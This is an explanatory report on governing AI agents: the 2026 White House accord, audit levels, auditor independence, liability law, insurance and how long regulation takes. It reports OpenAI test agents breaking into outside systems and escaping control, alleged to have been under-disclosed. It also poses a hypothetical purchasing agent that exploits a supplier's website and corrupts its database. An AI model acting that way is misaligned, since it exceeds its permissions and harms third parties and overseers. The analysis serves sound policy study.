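### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control, and Stan gives the deadlines that followed in December:

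| Layer | Purpose | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour, and keep them from hacking other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
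| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called this voluntary arrangement morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company sets its own minimum standards, due in January, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as intended even if those controls are too weak.

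The accord is still useful because it gives these companies their first common deadline for hiring an auditor, and journalists and investors can see who misses it. The signatories also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but that doesn't seem close. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the White House group in charge has 120 days from 15 October, or until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its first official meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

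### How much an audit could find

An audit can mean anything from reading a company's documents to searching its computers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published eight months before the accord, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust the result:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum |
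| AAL-2 | More about the company as a whole, with more private information and less reliance on its word | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More again, taking fewer of the company's claims on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company isn't deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

None of the accord's four layers sets an audit level like these, so a company could probably keep its promise with an AAL-1 audit, or perhaps something weaker.

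The events of July are a good argument for AAL-2. OpenAI had software that could have caught its agents early but didn't run it on the tests in question. An auditor who examined only the models that customers use would have missed this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a company's security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

Brundage and colleagues also note that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They propose that each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing things such as management in depth, carry out extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the rest automatically. Under such a system, DigiNotar's three-year certificate would have been much less reassuring.

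The accord and these proposals cover the companies that develop the leading models. Neither provides for an audit of the shop that writes the refund agent's instructions and decides how much money the agent can send. A good audit of the model supplier would be useful to that shop, but it wouldn't show that the shop had designed its agent properly, much as testing the steel in a bridge doesn't show that the bridge was designed properly.

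### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An audit firm could help design a company's controls, agree to examine only part of them, and then issue a favourable report. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less work.

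Both auditors come from firms that would probably gain from stricter rules, but the evidence supports such rules. In Gujarat, false reports fell by 80% after several changes, one of which was that plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

The accord's four layers closely resemble the rules for company accounts, but they don't include oversight of the auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. In 2002 Congress put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. Auditors still have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them.

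Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. They call for urgent study of ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that might do the audits, including METR, or benefit from them, such as the AI Underwriting Company. But policing auditors would constrain those organisations too.

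The small number of companies makes the conflict worse. An auditor who offends one of the six signatories could lose a sixth of the customers the accord creates. METR's investigators have acknowledged worrying about future invitations, even though METR took no fee from OpenAI. According to Johnson, critics also ask why OpenAI and Anthropic rely so much on a few small research groups rather than established security firms. Established firms depend less on any one client, but many know less about how models behave, so a good audit probably needs both kinds of expertise.

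Copying the Gujarat system would be fairly easy with only six companies. The companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The harder problems would be finding enough qualified people and persuading each company to show its secrets to an auditor it hadn't chosen.

### Who could act as a gatekeeper

The US government can't currently keep an AI model off the market the way the FDA can block a heart valve. A June executive order created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their latest technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the framework gives the government no authority to approve or block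 a launch.

The government has more power as a customer. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audits into public purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. FedRAMP, which sets the security checks for cloud services that federal agencies use, is a precedent. Like the old compiler tests, such a rule works only while enough suppliers want to sell to the government. It would affect a maker of general office agents much more than a small firm that builds refund agents for shops.

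Cloud providers could reach many of those small firms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the models and computers that agents run on, so they could require separate logins and tamper-proof records, and cut off builders who refuse. App stores could do the same for the agents they distribute. But cloud providers earn money from every agent they host, and builders can run open-weight models on their own machines. Amazon and Microsoft haven't signed the accord either.

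A gatekeeper may also have motives besides safety. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of Amazon's store, complaining that the agent didn't identify itself. Expecting an agent to identify itself is reasonable, but Amazon has its own shopping assistant and good reason to keep rivals away from its customers.

Payment networks are probably the most promising gatekeepers for agents that spend money, because they can check every payment automatically. In October 2025 Visa introduced a way for merchants to recognise approved agents by a digital signature. A month earlier, Google had announced a payments protocol that lets a customer sign a statement of what the agent may buy, such as running shoes for up to $120. If the agent tries to spend $200, the seller or payment company can refuse the purchase because it exceeds the customer's permission.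 These checks can't establish that the agent chose the right shoes, and they can't stop harmful actions that involve no payment, such as deleting a database.

### Would early standards lock in bad practice?

The main case against setting standards for agents now is that nobody knows enough to write good ones. Builders would keep following a bad rule because auditors checked for it, even after researchers had found something better. Large companies would have the most influence over the standards and could most easily afford to comply.

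Password rules show how audits can help keep outdated standards in use. In the early 2000s NIST published guidance that led many organisations to require mixed character types and regular password changes. People chose predictable variations, such as adding a 1 and then a 2. NIST reversed the advice in 2017, but some organisations kept the old rules for years, partly because their auditors still expected them.

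Bad practice can also become entrenched without an official standard. MCP's first version had no standard way for a remote server to check who was connecting to it, and developers were already building on that version when a revision added one in March 2025. The revision took only four months because MCP's developers could publish a new version themselves. An official standards body would almost certainly have taken longer, but it could still give each rule an expiry date so that nobody has to campaign to remove it.

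The risk also depends on what the standard covers. A rule that every agent must use a particular filter against prompt injection could be obsolete within a year. Tamper-proof records, separate logins and limits on payments have been used in computer security for decades and would be useful whatever model the agent uses. The case for waiting is much stronger for pass marks on an agent's judgement, because a bad test would reward builders for agents that are good at passing it.

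## Liability and insurance for agents

A company that ignores every voluntary standard may still have to pay if its agent harms somebody. The threat of liability matters more than usual in the United States because the Trump administration is relying on it instead of new rules. But it is often unclear who would have to pay, even after a fairly simple accident.

### A purchasing agent breaks into a supplier's database

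Suppose a pump manufacturer uses an agent to order parts. The manufacturer wrote the agent's instructions and rents the model from an AI developer. A manager asks the agent to find 500 valves by Friday. The agent tries a supplier that the manufacturer has never dealt with, whose website doesn't show what is in stock. Without anyone's instruction or knowledge, the agent exploits a flaw in the site to read the stock database and corrupts the data. The supplier spends $50,000 on repairs and loses $250,000 in sales.

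The supplier could sue the manufacturer for negligence, but it would have to show that a prudent company would have restricted the agent, perhaps to a list of approved websites. That is hard to do when practice is so unsettled. The supplier also has no contract with the manufacturer, so it faces the usual bar on claims for purely financial losses. American courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. If it does, the supplier can probably claim its lost sales too; otherwise it may get nothing.

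A negligence claim against the developer has the same problems, and the developer will also argue that it couldn't foresee what a customer's agent would do. OpenAI has used a similar defence in a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That defence should be weaker when the agent itself does the hacking, because developers test their models' hacking skills and often publish the results.

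Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for injuries and damaged property. The supplier could bring this claim only against the developer, because the manufacturer built the agent for its own use and didn't sell it. American courts have often been reluctant to call software a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over Character.AI's chatbot app to proceed. The supplier would also have to prove a defect, which in many states means showing that a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. That is close to proving negligence, and nobody may know what a safer design for a language model would be.

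The law of agency probably wouldn't give the supplier a better claim. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit as part of their work, so if a human employee had broken into the database to get the order done, the manufacturer might have had to pay however well it supervised its staff. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that the law places duties on persons, and AI agents aren't persons. The agent therefore broke no legal duty and committed no wrong for which the manufacturer could be liable. A court would probably treat the agent as a tool and ask whether the manufacturer used it carelessly, so the supplier would still have to prove negligence.

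| Claim | Against the manufacturer | Against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Possible, if a prudent company would have restricted the agent | Harder, because the developer didn't choose the agent's task or permissions |
| Product liability | Fails, because the manufacturer sold nothing | Possible, if the model is a product and a safer design existed |
| Agency | Weak, because an AI agent can't commit a legal wrong | Weaker still, because the agent was working for the manufacturer |

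Courts have been more willing to hold companies to what their software says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026. Google could not avoid liability by arguing that users know to check them. American law also generally binds a company to contracts its software makes, so if the agent had ordered 5,000 valves by mistake, the manufacturer would probably have had to negotiate to get out of the contract. Oddly, the supplier would be in a stronger position after an unwanted order than after a break-in.

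### A hacking law written for people

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, doesn't help the supplier much either. Its hacking offences require that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, for example by deliberately entering a computer without permission. The manufacturer only wanted valves and the developer had never heard of the supplier, so neither intended the intrusion. The act lets some victims sue for their losses, but only if they can identify a person who violated it.

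Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent might commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This seems right about the hacking law, except where somebody deploys an agent expecting it to break in. It is too strong if it also covers negligence, where there is at least a chance that the supplier would be held liable. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic at the Senate's September hearing. He said that state tort law (the law of negligence and similar wrongs) and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both be used to hold AI companies to account, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

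According to *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), the gaps are largest for the companies that develop the models. That is unfortunate, because the developer knows far more than the manufacturer about whether its model is likely to hack a website.

### Washington's preference for lawsuits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI's creators liable for what they build. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Their position would be more convincing if existing law gave people like the valve supplier a good claim. Several members of Congress have proposed ways to provide one:

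| Proposal | What it would change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Hawley and Durbin) | Class AI systems as products, so that victims can use product liability law | Introduced in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by agents | Announced in September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | Draft released in October 2026 |

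Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker. The AI LEAD Act would settle whether the developer's model is a product, but the supplier might still have to prove a defect.

The Hawley-Murphy bill would amend the hacking law. A Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes separate tests for developers and operators. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An operator, such as the pump manufacturer, would be liable only if it knowingly ran the risk. The supplier would then have a decent claim against the developer, but a manufacturer that had never thought about hacking would probably avoid liability. The penalties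 could be criminal as well as civil, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, wants to make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Under her draft, the valve supplier wouldn't have to argue about what a careful developer would have done. Courts could reach a similar result without Congress by treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. According to LaCasse, Ohm recommended a narrower form of strict liability, for serious injuries and deaths linked to AI cyberattacks, which would not cover the valve supplier.

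None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the September hearing stressed competition with China instead.

### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it strictly controlled these tests.

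California claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by a community. Both claims avoid the worst gaps in the law because the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to hack anyone or that California itself lost money.

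Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of hiding the extent of the problem. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company answered the state's subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI has said that the July incident didn't affect its customers' data.

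California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and remove the nuisance. It also wants each of the two OpenAI entities it sued to pay up to $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the maximum is 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, which is a trivial sum for OpenAI. If each misleading statement to each customer counts, the total could be enormous. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because the company had sent out so many misleading communications.

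The case has barely begun. A judge or a settlement could require specific monitoring and isolation, which could matter more than any payment because other developers would then know what California expects. But if courts punish companies for breaking their own published safety policies, the easiest response is to publish vaguer policies.

Four nonprofit groups brought a similar complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX the same month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand. This case looks weaker than the state's because private parties can sue under that law only if the unfair practice cost them money or property.

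### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive establishes that software is a product, which had been disputed. Member states have to put it into national law by 9 December 2026, but some will probably be late, as often happens with directives. Victims in those countries may have to wait longer for the full benefit, because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company.

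Liability under the directive is strict, but a victim still has to prove a defect, harm and a link between them. The directive makes this proof easier. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect when the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, provided the victim shows that a defect was likely. Makers remain responsible for defects in later updates that they control, and they can't exclude their liability to victims by contract.

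This would still not help the valve supplier, because only individuals can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. If the agent had deleted somebody's family photographs, the owner could claim against the maker of the agent and, if the model was defective, against the model's developer. A company that builds a product for its own use counts as a maker, so the pump manufacturer couldn't avoid such a claim just because it never sold the agent.

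Businesses have to rely on national negligence law, and in 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made negligence by AI companies easier to prove.

### How a lawsuit could turn a standard into a duty

A court that hears the supplier's negligence claim has to decide what reasonable care would have been. One approach compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a list of approved websites costs $2,000 to set up and reduces the chance of a $300,000 accident from 2% to 0.5%. The list prevents $4,500 in expected harm (1.5% of $300,000), which is more than it costs, so leaving it out was careless. This approach is hard to apply because nobody knows the actual probability of an accident with or without the list.

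Published standards can fill this gap. The supplier's lawyer could show the court the federal guidance that recommends approved lists, and ask why the manufacturer didn't use one. The manufacturer would reply that the guidance is voluntary and mainly for companies that train or test very capable agents. It might win the first such case, but after a loss or two, lawyers would tell most companies to follow the guidance, which would make it close to a rule in practice.

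Following common practice isn't a complete defence. In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio to receive weather reports, and few tug owners then supplied one. A federal appeals court held the owners liable anyway in 1932, reasoning that radios were cheap and useful, and that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Agent builders could likewise be held liable for not keeping tamper-proof records if such records are cheap, even if hardly anybody else keeps them.

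Legislatures can make the link between following standards and taking reasonable care more explicit. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if they followed a recognised security framework, such as NIST's. This gives firms a reason to adopt a standard before a breach happens.

Strict liability gives courts less reason to spell out which precautions developers should take, because they only have to decide whether a defect or a dangerous activity caused the harm. But it gives developers a reason to look for precautions that aren't yet in any standard. Trahan's draft might therefore make agents safer in areas where Hawley and Murphy's bill would instead produce clearer rules.

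### Insurers are pulling back

Insurers can also spread good practice, as boiler insurers did by inspecting boilers before covering them. After a surge in ransomware claims around 2020, many cyber insurers stopped covering firms that didn't require a second proof of identity at login. But Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that doesn't expect to pay for harm to strangers has no reason to insure against it.

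Many insurers currently prefer to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own. The pump manufacturer might not be covered even without an exclusion, because standard business liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property.

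A few insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 the startup Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI product performs much worse than it did in an earlier assessment. The AI Underwriting Company links its insurance to the tests in its AIUC-1 standard. These policies are promising because an insurer loses money if its tests miss something important, while a certifier usually doesn't.

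The main problem is that insurers have too little data to price cover accurately. If the manufacturer's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $300,000 loss, fair cover costs $3,000 plus expenses. If the insurer knows only that the chance is between 0.2% and 5%, the fair price before expenses could be anywhere from $600 to $15,000. An insurer that has seen 25 similar claims can estimate their frequency only to within about 40%, and it needs about 400 to get within 10%. By the time it has 400, most of its customers will have switched models. Test results can partly replace claims data, but only if agents fail as often in tests as in real use.

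Shared models create a different problem, because one fault can cause many claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 10 claims, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%. If the companies all use the same model, and the losses come only from a bad update that makes every agent fail at once, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The average loss is $10 million in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive a $1 billion loss.

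Even that wouldn't be enough for the worst accidents. The nonprofits' complaint cites Anthropic's admission in its stock market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

### Four objections to relying on liability

Large groups of lawsuits against medical device makers lasted about seven years on average, so a ruling on an agent built in 2026 might not come until 2033, when it may offer little guidance about the agents then in use. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the usual reply, that liability gives companies a reason to find risks and build protections before release. That is true if companies can predict what courts will require. The incentive works better for permissions and record-keeping, which change slowly, than for anything that depends on a particular model.

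Some harms are also larger than any company can pay for. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI accepts that existing law doesn't deter very large harms well enough, but argues that liability suits AI because people can often trace the harm to a particular system and company. For very large harms, Weil proposes letting people sue over disasters that were nearly catastrophic (Filan, 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*).

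Suppose a company's tests carry a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster and a 10% chance of a minor break-in. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million, but no court could collect damages for the disaster afterwards. If courts instead added $1 billion to the damages for a minor break-in, the company's expected cost would also be $100 million (10% of $1 billion). However, this requires an estimate of the chance of disaster, and experts disagree greatly about that. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's actual loss. If the break-in did $1 million of damage, the added $1 billion would be 1,000 times the loss.

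Compulsory insurance is less ambitious and has a precedent in American nuclear power. Operators must buy about $500 million of private cover for each site and, after a serious accident, contribute to a common fund of more than $15 billion. The law caps their liability at that total.

Contracts can shift the cost to somebody else. The developer's terms may require the pump manufacturer to reimburse it for any claim the agent causes. The supplier never signed those terms and can still sue the developer, but the developer then recovers the money from the manufacturer and has less reason to improve the model. This isn't always bad, since the manufacturer did choose the agent's permissions, but it is a problem when a small firm takes on a risk that only the developer can reduce. Large customers can negotiate better terms. Several developers promised in 2023 to defend business customers against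 copyright claims, and they might do the same for hacking claims if enough customers insisted.

The last objection is that liability discourages useful products. There is some evidence for this, since implant patents fell after lawsuits against suppliers. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has argued that conflicting state rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers, and that the norms of AI are too new for tort law to apply. Weil (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Liability* that blocking state rules in advance would leave a regulatory vacuum. Frazier is probably right that a small firm can't follow 50 different rules. But the newness of the norms is a reason for courts to be careful, or for strict liability, which doesn't depend on norms, and not a good reason to make the valve supplier pay for somebody else's experiment.

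ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes two ways to compensate victims or encourage care without ordinary lawsuits: immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose how they work, and a fund that pays victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. A fund would suit the valve supplier well, but it would give developers little reason to be careful unless those with worse records paid more into it. Immunity is riskier. Charles Riegel lost his right to sue over a catheter, but the FDA had examined that device closely, and no AI audit is yet nearly as thorough.

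## How long each step took, and what that implies for agents

The older fields give some idea of how long lawsuits, standards and audits take. It helps to separate three intervals. The first runs from an event to the first rule made in response. The second runs from a rule to real enforcement, when somebody checks compliance and can penalize failure. The third runs from a technology's first wide use to a theory or code that ordinary practitioners can apply.

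| Field | Event to first rule | Rule to real enforcement | Wide use to codified theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges (Silver Bridge, 1967) | 8 months to a law, 3 years 4 months to standards | About 2 years 8 months | About 70 years, from the first iron bridge (1779) to formal analysis (1850) |
| Steamboat boilers (*Moselle*, 1838) | About 10 weeks | 14 years | About 110 years, to the 1914 code |
| Compilers | No disaster | A year or less to tests, longer to purchasing rules | 8 years to a theory, 9 to a standard |
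| Web certificates (DigiNotar, 2011) | 16 months | 15 months to Mozilla's requirement, over 6 years to Chrome's | None; the cryptography is older than the web |
| Medical software (Therac-25, 1985) | About 5 years | About 6 years, to binding design rules | About 20 years, counted from the accidents |
| AI agents (Hugging Face, 2026) | 11 weeks to a voluntary accord; no binding rule yet | None yet | None yet |

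The Silver Bridge fell on 15 December 1967, and President Johnson signed the highway act 252 days later. Roads & Bridges' *FHWA’s National Bridge Inspection Standards program reaches milestone* dates the inspection standards to 27 April 1971, 3 years and 4 months after the collapse. By the end of 1973, the states had inventoried most of the 274,000 bridges the standards covered.

The time from public disclosure of the DigiNotar breach to a new rule depends on which rule is counted. The baseline rules came 86 days later, but drafting had begun in about 2009. The network security rules of January 2013 were the first made in response to the breach. Chrome's logging requirement covers certificates issued after 30 April 2018, 6 years and 8 months after the disclosure.

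IEC 62304 came out in 2006, 19 to 21 years after the Therac-25 overdoses, which ran from June 1985 to January 1987. FORTRAN reached its users in April 1957, Knuth published LR parsing in 1965, and the FORTRAN standard followed in 1966.

Legislators can act within months of a disaster. Enforcement usually took longer, especially for steamboats, where the first law set no test for boilers to pass. The time it took to develop a theory varied most, and it was shortest for compilers, where people could say exactly what a compiler was supposed to do.

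### Where agents stand

By these measures the response to the Hugging Face break-in of 11 July 2026 was quick. House members had a bill after 54 days, six companies signed the White House accord after 80, and California sued OpenAI after 128. But by early December, nearly five months after the break-in, it had led to no new binding rule in the United States. The bill wasn't law, the accord and its deadlines were voluntary, and California was relying on older laws. The EU's high-risk requirements will bind some agents from December 2027, but the EU wrote them before the break-in.

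Five months isn't slow, since the law that followed the Silver Bridge collapse took eight. If the response to the break-in follows the same schedule, Congress would pass a law around March 2027, and detailed standards would follow in November 2029. If the Therac-25 and its software standard are the better comparison, the standards would arrive in about 2047. These two estimates are 18 years apart, so a forecast based on this method needs a lot of other evidence.

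### How far to trust the comparison

Five fields are a small sample. Suppose, generously, that agents are similar enough to the older fields that each of the six is equally likely to be the fastest or the slowest. Agents would then have a one in six chance of being the fastest and the same chance of being the slowest, so even with perfect dates, they would fall outside the historical range a third of the time.

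All five fields also matured. Leaving out fields that never matured makes the typical lag look too short, because their lags never ended. Redwine and Riddle's 17-year average for software technologies may be too low for the same reason.

The time a field takes to mature depends on which milestones are used to measure it. Shaw gives a timeline for software architecture, the study of how to organise large programs. Researchers began to identify common designs in 1985, worked out the main concepts from 1992, and saw the ideas reach commercial use and teaching in 2000. That is 15 years from the start of the research, which fits Redwine and Riddle's pattern well. But counting from the work on concepts, as Shaw has described the pattern elsewhere, gives only eight years, below their minimum of 11. For bridges, Shaw's milestones include tables of material properties in 1750, formal analysis of a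 structure in 1850, and a systematic theory in 1950, so the lag could be short or long depending on which milestones are compared.

People can also choose the history that suits their conclusion. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from very different parts of nuclear history. Work on rivalry between states tends to discuss deterrence, while work on domestic safety discusses the regulation of power stations. Even a single episode can support different lessons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Some authors treat the plan as evidence that a shock can briefly make radical proposals respectable, and others as a warning that rivals will refuse any deal that locks in one country's lead.

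The same thing could happen with agents. Someone who chose social media as the model, for example, could point to two decades of wide use with hardly any federal safety law in the United States.

Hatz accepts that history offers no counterfactuals and that one nuclear age is a sample of one, but still defends such comparisons because they supply useful concepts, widen the range of policies people consider, and show what won't work. None of this requires the two technologies to be closely alike. This is a good defence of using history for warnings. The failure of the 1838 steamboat act, for example, is a reason to doubt any inspection law without a test, whatever the technology. The defence is much weaker for predicting how long a step will take, because that depends on how fast the technology, the legislature and the industry move. Hatz also notes that AI may change so quickly that the most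 relevant analogy shifts before researchers have finished studying it.

### AI that does the codifying

The best reason to expect shorter lags is that AI can now do some of the codifying. One example is formal verification, the computer-checked proof used for the CompCert compiler, which used to take an enormous amount of expert work. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that the proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or about half a day per line.

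In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* described how Claude, working largely by itself, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines. Mathematicians had begun a project to formalize the theorem in 2024 and expected it to take years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years.

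These are large savings, but the library proofs cover less than readers might assume from the headline number. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to particular ways of calling each library, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of computer. Under those conditions, they establish that the program won't crash or misuse memory, but not that it gives the right answer.

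Proofs like these could make the software around an agent much more trustworthy, including the code that enforces payment limits and keeps the agent off the internet. They would help less against mistakes in configuring that software. Claude entered other organisations' systems because a test environment had a real internet connection, and a flawless library would not have prevented this.

A theory of the agent's own behaviour is harder because nobody has a precise statement to prove. AI might still help by measuring that behaviour. Suppose a team needs six months to measure how often refund agents fail with different tools and policies, and the supplier replaces the model every four months. The team's table of failure rates would be out of date before they finished it. If AI could do the same work in two weeks, builders would have about 15 weeks to use the table before the next model arrived.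 The steel company's beam tables lasted for years because steel changed slowly, but tables for agents could work if people could remake them fast enough.

### Earlier official attention

Governments have also begun regulating sooner. High-pressure steam engines spread soon after 1800, but Congress didn't pass its first boiler law until 1838. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, before most businesses had tried an agent.

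Some of the technology for enforcement already exists too. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI while people are using it, rather than during training. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. On the paper's scale, a method that needs only integration or scaling up is roughly two to three years from readiness, and one that still lacks key components is five to ten years away.

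The ratings show that the technology exists, but working enforcement requires much more. Ansari found no method that would be adequate against a very capable state running the AI itself. The ratings are also mostly one person's judgement, although a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven items they both scored.

Early attention can also go to the wrong place. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. That threshold doesn't count the computation used to run the model, or the tools and loop that turn it into an agent. A developer can therefore make a system more capable without crossing it.

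### Models that change faster than rules

The best reason to expect longer lags is that the technology may not stay the same for long enough. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is accelerating that work, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate, which is that the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

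At that rate, a rule that took as long as the bridge inspection standards would arrive after 6.4 years' worth of progress at the old pace (1.9 × 3.37 years). The 1.9 multiplier is quite uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

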